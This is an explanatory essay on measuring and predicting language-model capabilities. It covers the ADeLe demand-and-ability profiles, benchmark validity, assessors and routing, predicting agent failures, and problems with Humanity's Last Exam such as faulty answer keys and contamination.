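Zhou and colleagues found questions that GPT-4o had rated at least two levels higher than the human raters did, but none that it had rated two levels lower. For example, GPT-4o put a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied sciences, while the human raters put it at 0. If GPT-4o overrates some easy questions, a model that answers them correctly gets credit for handling harder ones, and its estimated ability comes out too high.

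The choice of rater seems to matter little as long as it is a strong model. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the people almost as well as GPT-4o did, at 0.83, while Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.74. GPT-4o's ratings also hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions.

### From answers to an ability level

Questions that require only knowledge of natural science would test it most cleanly, but there are very few of them. Covering every mixture of demands is also impossible, because six levels on 18 scales give about 100 trillion combinations. Zhou and colleagues instead use what they call a dominant slice for each scale, which keeps only the questions whose level on that scale is at least as high as on any other. The question about the 58-year-old man is at level 5 for applied sciences and level 4 for natural sciences, so it counts towards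 applied sciences but not natural sciences. A model that got it wrong might have lacked the applied knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the remaining steps with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Meta model they tested. The natural-science slice contains 3,785 questions: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. They calculate the model's accuracy at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability in natural science is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 4.3. The model should therefore get more than half of level-3 questions right and fewer than half of level-5 questions. A model with an ability of 4 would get half of level-4 questions wrong, so it could not be relied on to answer them.

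On the same 3,785 questions, the model's accuracy is 62%. The researchers show how this differs from its ability with a thought experiment in which the test includes each level-5 question 500 times. About 350,000 level-5 questions would far outnumber the other 3,086, and overall accuracy would fall below 40%, close to the model's accuracy at level 5. Its ability would still be 4.3, because the accuracy at each level would not change and the fit gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 questions.

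This example is somewhat too favourable to the method because it only repeats questions already in the battery. An ADeLe ability still depends on the questions, even if it doesn't depend on other models. New level-5 questions might be harder for the model than the old ones, which would shift the curve. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the dominant slice makes their results depend on which demands occur together in the battery. A level-2 question in the natural-science slice needs no other ability above level 2, but a level-5 question may also need level-5 logic, so some of the drop in accuracy at the top of the scale may come from logic.

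The estimates are least certain for very strong and very weak models. The researchers assume that accuracy is zero at level 20 so that every curve eventually falls, and they give this imaginary point half of the total weight in the fit. The best models still answer many level-5 questions correctly, so an ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation that depends partly on this assumption.

Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve. When the curve starts near 100%, this area is almost the same as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. But a very weak model may fail most questions at every level, sometimes because it can't follow the instructions. The area under its curve is still above zero, but the curve never reaches 50%, so its ability can't be interpreted as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

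### Why a chart of accuracies is not an ability profile

Researchers often present a model's results as a radar chart, with a spoke for each subject and a point on each spoke marking the model's accuracy. This chart looks like a capability profile, but its shape depends on how hard the questions in each subject happen to be.

Suppose a model answers 90% of level-2 questions and 60% of level-4 questions, both in logic and in natural science. If 80% of the logic questions are at level 2 and the rest at level 4, and the science test has the opposite mix, the model scores 84% in logic and 66% in science. The radar chart would show the model as better at logic, although its ability is the same in both subjects and only the mix of question levels differs.

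Zhou and colleagues give a real example with a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains school-level arithmetic problems, but 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems. A spoke labelled "mathematical reasoning" could show either figure. The model's ability is 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question is at level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 1 for logical reasoning, while a typical question from the hard half of OlymMATH is at about level 4 on these scales, and some are at level 5.

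The same model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 59.1% on GPQA. GPQA's questions require less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems but much more knowledge of natural and applied science. Despite the similar scores, the model probably loses marks for different reasons on each test. Better reasoning would help more on the olympiad problems, and more knowledge on GPQA.

### Many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to

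Researchers can also use the ratings to assess a benchmark's construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions average at least level 2 on that ability's scale and include both easy and hard ones, with a standard deviation of at least 1. The questions should also average below level 2 on every ability the benchmark is not meant to test. They conclude that none of their 20 benchmarks does well on both criteria.

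Six of the 20 benchmarks measure none of the 18 scales by this standard. For the other 14, the ADeLe Team reports a validity percentage, which is the number of scales that a benchmark is both claimed and found to measure, divided by the number that it is claimed or found to measure. SciBench, for example, is claimed to measure five scales but measures two of those and no others, which gives 40%. Nine of the 14 benchmarks score 0%.

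| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | What it measures by the ADeLe criteria | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | Natural and applied sciences | 40% |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Applied sciences | 17% |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied and social sciences | 0% |
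| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning | 0% |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge | 0% |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving and analytical skills | Atypicality | 0% |

MedCalcBench shows how a benchmark's label can mislead. Its questions ask a model to extract details from a patient's record and calculate a medical value. According to the ratings, the questions differ mainly in how much information the model has to search through, so a higher score is better evidence of careful reading than of skill at medical calculation. GPT-4o scored 98.3% on the SAT questions, and the researchers suspect contamination because this kind of question is very familiar.

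However, the percentages understate the validity of broad exams. MMLU-Pro includes law, history, physics and chemistry. Its law questions need no natural science, so the exam's average demand for natural science is low even if its physics and chemistry questions test the subject well. The researchers also had to translate each benchmark's description into their own scales. They took "knowledge" in MMLU-Pro's description to mean all five knowledge scales, including everyday knowledge, which its makers may not have intended. A benchmark on which every question needs level-4 logic would also fail the standard-deviation test, although it might separate strong models very well. A validity of 0% is therefore a good reason to distrust a benchmark's label, but the benchmark may still be useful.

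The profiles are more convincing when they explain why benchmarks with the same label have led to opposite conclusions. Many developers have cited high scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, as evidence that models can reason. But only one model scored above 20% on a test based on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and its creators concluded that models were inadequate at rigorous proof. Zhou and colleagues rated most MATH500 problems at level 2 or 3 for reasoning and the olympiad problems at level 4 or 5. A model with reasoning ability between these levels would do well on the first test and badly on the second, so the results do not conflict. The olympiad scores are from 2025, and current models are much stronger at mathematics.

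Something other than harder reasoning can also lower a score. RIMO, another set of olympiad problems, has one version that requires a number and another that requires the steps of a proof. Models did worse on the proofs, and the RIMO paper attributed this to weak mathematical reasoning. But the ratings show only a small rise in the reasoning required. The demands for verbal expression and for monitoring one's own thinking rose more, and the proof version also used a different grading method. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores.

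### What the profiles of 15 models showed

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models. Six were from OpenAI, ranging from Babbage-002, an early, weak model, to o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Five were Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The other four were small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1, its large reasoning model. Accuracy on the whole battery ranged from 10.2% for Babbage-002 to 84.3% for o1.

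Levels on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, with larger models reaching higher levels and DeepSeek's small ones comparatively low. The reasoning models were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and at social cognition, which surprised the researchers. Even a DeepSeek reasoning model with only 7 billion parameters showed these improvements.

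An average can hide these differences. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model answered 69.8% of the battery correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 29 times as large, answered 68.3%. Based on the general pattern, the small model's score probably depends more on reasoning and the large model's more on knowledge. If so, the large model would be better for recalling facts without looking them up, although its average is slightly lower.

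The evidence about size is fairly good because it includes a comparison of five models from one family. The evidence about reasoning is weaker. DeepSeek made its small models by further training Qwen models, but the original Qwen models were not among the 15, so the study doesn't compare the same model before and after that training. The researchers also let the reasoning models write about eight times as much per answer as the others.

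The finding on social cognition is also weakened because the models were not all compared on the same set of questions. According to the labels on Zhou and colleagues' charts, the curves for the DeepSeek models use 1,237 questions, while those for GPT-4o and the Llama models use 343.

Making a model larger had diminishing returns. Among the Llama models, accuracy rose by 18 points between 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, but by only 4 points between 90 billion and 405 billion. Accuracy can level off because scores are already close to the test's maximum. Abilities have no such ceiling, yet they also levelled off on nearly every scale, which suggests that the largest models really gained less.

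### Other lists of abilities

Other groups have also chosen their list of abilities in advance. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, the leading account of human abilities in psychology. According to the ADeLe Team, Hendrycks's group then calculated a single percentage from the categories. This makes it easy to state how far a model is from AGI as they define it, but it brings back the problems of a single score.

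Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026. The ADeLe Team considers it better grounded than Hendrycks's, but objects that neither list provides general scales for comparing abilities with tasks, so a model's result is little help in predicting whether it can do a new task. The ADeLe Team is judging competitors here, but the lack of a common scale is a limitation for anyone who wants to match a model to a task.

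The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own indicators in June 2025. Experts assign each model a level instead of calculating it from test results. The ADeLe Team considers this method less robust than its own but simpler, and potentially useful to policymakers. Experts can judge abilities for which no good test exists. But if two experts disagree about a level, they have no calculation to check, whereas anyone can rerun the ADeLe battery.

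The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of list matters little if researchers then test how well it predicts models' successes and failures. The team's results only partly support this. Zhou and colleagues also rated the battery using Bloom's taxonomy, a classic list of learning goals, and a list of six common uses of AI. Both predicted success considerably less well than the ADeLe scales did. Testing can apparently show that a list is poor, but researchers cannot always fix it.

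### How far the profiles can be trusted

An obvious objection to ADeLe is that it describes models in human categories. Zhou and colleagues reply that they do not assume models and people share the same structure of abilities. They only require that people can understand each scale and imagine tasks that need one ability without another. This is a reasonable defense of the list of abilities. The levels on each scale are harder to defend, because they reflect what people find difficult, and models sometimes fail at things people find easy.

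In 2024, a leading model gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The rubrics should place this question at a low level on every scale, so a model with high abilities would be expected to answer it correctly, and its profile would not explain the failure. ADeLe can show that a model is better at logic than at social cognition. It is much less suited to showing that a model solves most hard logic problems but fails a few easy ones, because the fitted curve can only fall as the level rises.

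Some scales also work better than others. If the ratings are right, models should do worse on questions with higher levels. Zhou and colleagues found this on 17 of the 18 scales when they looked only at questions in each scale's dominant slice. Spatial and physical reasoning was the exception. The relation was also weak for social cognition, everyday knowledge and the social sciences. They attribute this to the small number of suitable questions in the battery. That is plausible, but a model's level on these four scales is still less trustworthy than its level in, say, logical reasoning.

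Another concern is that GPT-4o is both rater and test-taker. If it misjudges the questions it also gets wrong, its own profile will be distorted. The researchers compared its rating errors with its wrong answers and found almost no correlation on average (−0.06). On individual scales the correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but with only 50 questions per scale, much of that variation could be chance. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the rater gave similar results, which is also reassuring.

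ADeLe's first version covers only text, so it does not measure how well a model understands pictures. Its rubrics and questions are all in English. It also measures only a model's abilities, not its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring both, and calls the tendencies "propensities".

The 15 published profiles are also old. The strongest model among them is o1, from December 2024, which the researchers ran at low reasoning effort. Profiling a newer model would not be difficult, because the rubrics and ratings already exist and a reduced battery of 6,179 questions gives similar profiles at about a third of the cost. But o1 already answered 84.3% of the full battery correctly, and although the scales have no upper limit, the battery has very few good questions above level 5. A much stronger model would probably get most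 of the hardest questions right, so its abilities would have to be extrapolated.

Zhou and colleagues plan to add higher levels. They expect new questions at level 7 or 8 to leave the estimates for older models unchanged, because those models would fail nearly all of them. The estimates would stay the same only if the older models' curves were already close to zero at those levels. For models such as o1, whose curves extend well beyond level 5, the new questions would be the first real test of the extrapolation.

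## Can a profile predict success on an untried task?

A capability profile gives more detail than a single score about how a model did on past questions, but someone deciding whether to use the model wants to know how it will do on new ones. The profile is useful for that decision only if it helps predict how the model will do.

An average score is little help in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. With only that figure, the best estimate of its chance of answering any question from the competition correctly is 79.8%, however easy or hard the question is. The estimate will be about right over many such questions, but it doesn't show which ones the model will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues add that it is even less informative about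 questions from other exams.

### Matching demands with abilities

ADeLe puts questions and models on the same scales, so anyone can compare them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model has more than enough of three abilities, but it will probably fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the question needs level 4.

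The comparison also suggests which changes in ability would affect the result. Raising the model's third ability from 4 to 5 would make no difference, because the question needs only level 1. Raising the second from 2 to 4 would improve its chance of success only to about even, because an ability is the level at which a model succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model. If its quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, they expect its score on GSM8K would drop only slightly, because a typical question there needs only level 2. They expect a large drop if it fell to 1.

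To turn the comparison into a number, they calculate a chance of success for each ability separately:

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − demand)))

| | Model's ability | Question's demand | Difference | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second ability | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third ability | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Fourth ability | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

These four chances are hard to combine. Their ordinary average is 67%, which is far too high for a question the model will probably fail. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, gives more weight to the lowest value but is still 52%. Multiplying the chances gives 7%, but with all 18 scales a product would be low even for questions the model could easily answer. Zhou and colleagues got their best results from a formula between the ordinary average and the geometric mean, which gives 57% here. That is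 too high to use as a probability, but such figures can still help rank questions from safest to riskiest.

### Training a predictor

Learning the rule from the model's own past results is more accurate. An assessor is a small model trained to predict whether another model will succeed on a question, before that model has seen it. Zhou and colleagues built a separate assessor for each of their 15 language models. Each assessor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that apply a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. It takes the question's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess, and outputs a probability of success.

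The researchers compared their demand-based random forest with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One is also a random forest, but it uses an average of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the words. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, to predict success. Fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, whereas training the demand-based forest took about four seconds on a laptop processor once GPT-4o had rated the questions.

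A good assessor has to rank questions well and give realistic probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an assessor gives 90%, 80% and 40% to three questions the model gets right, and 60% and 20% to two it gets wrong. The success has the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If an assessor gave all five questions the model's average success rate of 60%, every pair would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

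Expected calibration error measures how closely the predicted probabilities match the share of questions the model gets right. The researchers sort the predictions into ten ranges, find the gap in each range between the average prediction and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by its number of questions. If a model gets 80 right out of 100 questions predicted at 90%, the gap is 0.10. If it also gets 30 right out of 100 predicted at 30%, the gap for those is zero and the overall error is 0.05. The five identical predictions of 60% are perfectly calibrated because the model got three of the five right, so good calibration alone doesn't show that an assessor can identify failures.

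### How well the ADeLe predictions work

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks withheld from training, and on whole benchmarks withheld from training. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Test questions | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
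| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| From withheld tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| From withheld benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels rank questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama does, but they have an advantage on new kinds of questions. On those, the embeddings do worse than chance on average. Their AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.40, so they tend to rank questions it fails above questions it answers correctly. The embeddings probably rely on associations between topics and success that hold in the training benchmarks but not in the withheld one.

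The result for familiar tasks is less impressive than it looks because the 20 benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. GPT-4o got 98.9% on one set of date calculations and 27.2% on a set of chemistry tasks, so an assessor could rank most successes above most failures just by recognising which benchmark each question came from. The assessor could not have learned the accuracy on a benchmark it had never seen, so 0.75 is the most informative of the three figures. It is well above chance, but it means the assessor ranks the failure above the success in a quarter of pairs.

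These figures also don't directly test the ability profile, because the assessors use the questions' demand levels and the model's past answers but not its 18 ability estimates. The untrained formula does use those estimates, and it reached an AUROC of 0.76 with a calibration error of 0.11 on the same battery used to estimate the abilities. Profiles can therefore rank questions reasonably well without further training, but a trained assessor gives much better probabilities.

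Assessors with only six inputs, including guessability, logical reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences, had an AUROC of 0.74 on withheld benchmarks, almost the same as with all 19. Assessors with only the extraneous scales and guessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on withheld benchmarks. So the ability and knowledge scales contribute most when the questions are unfamiliar.

### Where the predictions weaken

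Prediction gets worse on withheld benchmarks mainly for reasoning models. The AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on withheld benchmarks, while for o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and for the largest of the small DeepSeek models from 0.84 to 0.70. The fine-tuned Llama predicted the success of both these reasoning models with an AUROC of 0.70, so using the demand levels gave almost no advantage. This is a serious limitation because the leading models are now reasoning models.

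Zhou and colleagues give two explanations. Their 63 tasks cover only some combinations of demands, and a benchmark such as the chemistry one has combinations that the others lack, so withholding it leaves the assessor with few similar examples. The battery also has too few very hard questions, which makes it hard to separate the strongest models' failures from their successes. They expect a battery with wider coverage to raise the AUROC on new benchmarks to the level for familiar tasks. Until someone tests this, it seems optimistic for reasoning models.

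Assessors will make some errors on any set of questions. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer or remember one from training, and most reasoning models sample their output partly at random, so a model may succeed on one attempt at a question and fail on the next. Mistakes in rating demands and grading answers also make the assessors look slightly worse than they are.

### Refusing risky questions

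An assessor is most useful if someone acts on its predictions, for instance by sending risky questions to a person. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this use that scores each language model together with an assessor. The paper compares two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other fails less often overall but at unpredictable times. The first system can be safer despite its additional failures, because a human driver can take over at night.

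Pacchiardi and colleagues score the assessor and the model together, because an assessor scored alone could get a perfect result on a model that always fails. They rank the questions by predicted success, remove them step by step starting with the lowest, and record the model's accuracy on the rest. The score is the largest share of questions they can keep while the model's error rate stays within a limit of 5%, 10% or 20%.

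Suppose a company has 1,000 questions and a well-calibrated assessor that divides them into four groups. A wrong answer costs the company $10, and sending a question to an employee, who always gets it right, costs $1. Each row shows what happens if the model answers that group and all the safer ones:

| Lowest predicted chance accepted | Questions in this group | Correct in this group | Share of all questions answered | Error rate | Total cost |
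|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 40% | 5.0% | $800 |
| 85% | 300 | 255 | 70% | 9.3% | $950 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 90% | 16.1% | $1,550 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 100% | 21.5% | $2,150 |

If the company can tolerate a 10% error rate, it should set the cut-off at 85%, and the model can answer 70% of the questions. If it can tolerate only 5%, it has to set the cut-off at 95%, and the model can answer 40%. If the company knew only the model's average accuracy, 78.5%, it could not separate the groups and would have to refuse every question to meet either limit.

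The company could also choose the cut-off by cost. Letting the model answer is worthwhile only if the chance of an error multiplied by $10 is less than $1, so the predicted chance of success must be above 90%. Only the top group qualifies, and the total cost of $800 is the lowest in the table. If an error cost $5, the cut-off would fall to 80% and the second group would qualify too.

Both methods depend on the assessor staying calibrated. If the company starts to receive a new kind of question, the model's error rate in the top group could be 15% instead of the expected 5%. The company would therefore need to keep checking a sample of the answers it accepts.

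Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 12 assessors, which predict from a question's text whether a language model will answer it correctly, on each of 41 models using questions from MMLU-Pro. Most assessors performed close to chance, and a few reached an AUROC of about 0.7. The most accurate language model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so the best pairs of model and assessor could keep many questions while limiting errors to 20% of those kept. The share of questions kept fell sharply at a 10% limit and was close to zero at limits stricter than 5%. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so the best pair for a casual use may not be the best for a risky one. The shares were lower still when the researchers applied the assessors to another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

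These results are much weaker than ADeLe's on familiar tasks. One reason may be that the demand levels contain more useful information than the text representations. Another is that PredictaBoard's questions come from one exam, so recognising a question's source helps an assessor less. A company whose questions are all of one kind will probably get results closer to PredictaBoard's.

### How well people predict models

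Most users have no assessor and rely on their own judgement. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make that judgement. The study collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks from two benchmarks, of people seeing a model get something right or wrong and then judging whether it would succeed at something else. People generalised in consistent ways, and a language-processing model could predict their judgements.

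The language models did not always fail where people expected them to. Someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem may trust it with a simple one, as they would trust a person. When the stakes are high, people use a model only where they feel confident, so errors there matter most. Vafa and colleagues found that in these cases more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* notes that the mismatch can also make users underconfident, in which case they would not use the model for some tasks it could do.

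Other studies from this period also found that people predict poorly. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's answers. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Steyvers and others in which longer explanations from a model made users more confident in its answers, whether or not they were right. All of this work concerns models that are now old, so the size of the problem may have changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ability profiles could improve people's predictions, but they tested only automated predictors.

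### Choosing between models

Several systems from 2026 use profiles to route each request to a suitable model. This can save a lot of money because the strongest models cost 10 to 50 times as much per request as light ones, according to *HyDRA* (2026). HyDRA's router scores each request on how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use it requires, then picks the cheapest model whose listed capabilities meet all four requirements. The capabilities are in a separate file, so an operator can add a model or change a price without retraining the router.

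*Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents Topaz, a router that shows users the numbers behind its choice of model. A language model describes each benchmark and each task as a mix of skills, such as 70% logical reasoning and 30% writing. Topaz builds profiles of the available models from the benchmarks, matches them to the task, and weighs the match against cost. But a mix of skills does not show how much skill a task needs. An easy logic puzzle and a hard one could have the same mix, although only the hard one needs an expensive model.

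*RouteAlign* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the difficulty of each demand in its profiles. It also adjusts its estimates using results on tasks with similar content, and how much those results count depends on what the new task demands. Combining the two seems sensible, because a general profile can miss a weakness that shows up in a model's record on similar tasks.

Choosing a model is in one respect easier than predicting whether it will succeed. A router can still pick the best available model if its estimates for every model are ten points too high, but a company that used the same estimates to decide when to involve a person would accept too many errors.

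### Predicting agents

Prediction is harder for agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that its profiles describe models on their own, while a scaffold can make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, if a program keeps track of objects out of view, the model doesn't have to remember that they still exist. A profile of the model alone could therefore predict failure at a task that the agent can do.

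*Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats the model and the scaffold as separate influences on an agent's success, and estimates a task's difficulty from its description and other materials. The aim is to predict results for agents or tasks with no test data, because even one run through SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) also estimates difficulty before any agent has attempted a task. Its data cover 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, but each agent attempted each task it was given only 1.2 times on average. With so few repeats, the data can show which tasks are generally hard but not how often a particular agent would fail the same task on repeated attempts.

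That distinction matters when someone wants to stop an agent before it goes wrong. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, succeeding nine times at the easy one and once at the hard one. A predictor based only on which task is easier gives every run of the easy task the same high score and every run of the hard task the same low one. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within either task, because identical scores can't separate the runs that succeed from those that fail.

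*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) looked for this effect in benchmarks where the same agent had attempted the same task repeatedly. Early in a run, every kind of predictor, including those based on the model's internal activity, was weak at separating runs that would fail from runs that would succeed. Predictions improved later in the run and were better for weaker agents. An operator can therefore use such predictors to decide which tasks should get more computing time or a stronger agent, but has much less basis for stopping a particular run early.

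## Why does a high exam score not establish competence at the work?

An assessor predicts best when new questions resemble old ones, but work often looks very little like an exam. Licensing bodies still use exams to decide who may practise law or medicine, although the exams cover only part of either job. A bar exam, for example, does not test whether a lawyer notices that a client has left out an important fact. It is still useful because someone who has learned enough law to pass can usually do the rest of the job, at least after some supervised practice. When a language model passes the same exam, the result does not establish that it can do the rest of the job too.

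Inferring competence at a job from a high exam score requires two premises. The test-taker must have the skills that the exam tests, and test-takers with those skills must usually have the untested skills that the job needs. For people, the second premise is mostly true. A medical student who passes a licensing exam has usually spent years in classrooms and on hospital wards. Like nearly every adult, the student can also read a form, remember what a patient said an hour ago and ask for help when an instruction makes no sense. Exam boards have little reason to test abilities that all their candidates share.

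A model learns medicine mostly from text, so it can have the knowledge an exam tests without the other abilities the work requires. A high score may not show even that knowledge if the model has seen the questions before or recognises the right option without working out the answer.

Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but this is not enough to support the second premise, because an exam can rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough at the work. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a law exam and complete 5%, 15% and 30% of a law firm's assignments. The exam ranks them in the right order, but if human lawyers who score 70% on it complete 95% of the assignments, a firm that expected the same from the second model would be wrong about four assignments in five.

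### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known expert exam for language models. Its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, based on recent research into a medieval tradition of pronouncing Biblical Hebrew. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

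Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question went to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for a multiple-choice question, did worse on average than random guessing. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this condition. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these questions and selected from them. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short answer that another model can compare with the answer key.

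In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4%, but only on the questions without pictures. The scores were low partly because the filter had kept only questions that models of that generation got wrong. Phan and colleagues warned that small gains near zero were weak evidence of progress, but they thought models might score above 50% by the end of the year.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen quickly since early 2025. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7% in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 64.5% in June. Both models could use tools such as web search, so the rise reflects better tools as well as better models.

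Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently. They required every question to be precise and have a single accepted answer, and they rejected questions that were open-ended or depended on interpretation.

This makes grading easy, but it also removes much of what makes work difficult. An employee often has to decide what the question is and which information to trust. Some newer benchmarks restore these difficulties. According to *ShellBench* (2026), AutomationBench includes misleading records in its simulated business software. Workspace-Bench includes several old versions of the same file, so a model that knows everything in Humanity's Last Exam could still use an outdated version.

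The exam also gives full marks for a correct answer with faulty working. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to 79 of the exam's physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24, or about 16%, contained a false step. The exact share is uncertain, because the physicists and the AI reviewers who checked the solutions agreed in only 79% of cases on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author settled the disputes. An engineer who reused a faulty derivation with different numbers could get a wrong result.

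### Errors in the answer key

Every model can fail a question because the question is very hard or because its official answer is wrong. Selecting questions that models fail therefore also selects questions with wrong official answers.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the organisers keep only the questions that models are marked wrong on. If the models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. All 50 faulty questions remain too, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, and it would rise to about 51% if the models correctly answered 95% of the sound questions. The organisers then depend on human reviewers to find the mistakes, in subjects where few people know the answer.

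Several groups have found more mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam than an exam of this importance should have. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science. FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own literature-searching agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Another question required a maximum number of loading cycles for a fatigue calculation. The official answer assumed ten million, although one million is an equally standard convention.

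*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Experts approved 668 without changes and corrected 1,143. They could not settle the remaining 689, which were published separately with a note on the expertise each one needs. The researchers also recorded unclear wording, missing assumptions and flaws in the worked solutions, so a question that was not approved did not necessarily have a wrong official answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

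Part of that gain could come from how the researchers made the corrections. They asked several models to solve each question eight times and treated strong disagreement with the answer key as a sign that the key might be wrong. Human experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to check an answer closely if the models disagreed with it. Mistakes in the key that matched the models' answers may therefore have been left uncorrected more often.

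Faulty answer keys mostly make models look worse than they are, whereas contamination makes them look better. Zoom warns that search engines have indexed copies of Humanity's Last Exam, along with papers and blog posts about it, so an agent with web access may find an answer it was supposed to work out. The leaderboard marks agents whose developers mention some form of filtering, including both leading entries, but the mark doesn't indicate how well the filtering worked.

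These two problems make 64.7% hard to interpret as a level of expertise. A model that answered every question correctly would still score well below 100% on the original exam, and some of the points models earn may come from copied answers. A score on a corrected exam would be better evidence of academic knowledge, but it still wouldn't test the second premise.

### What happens when only one thing changes

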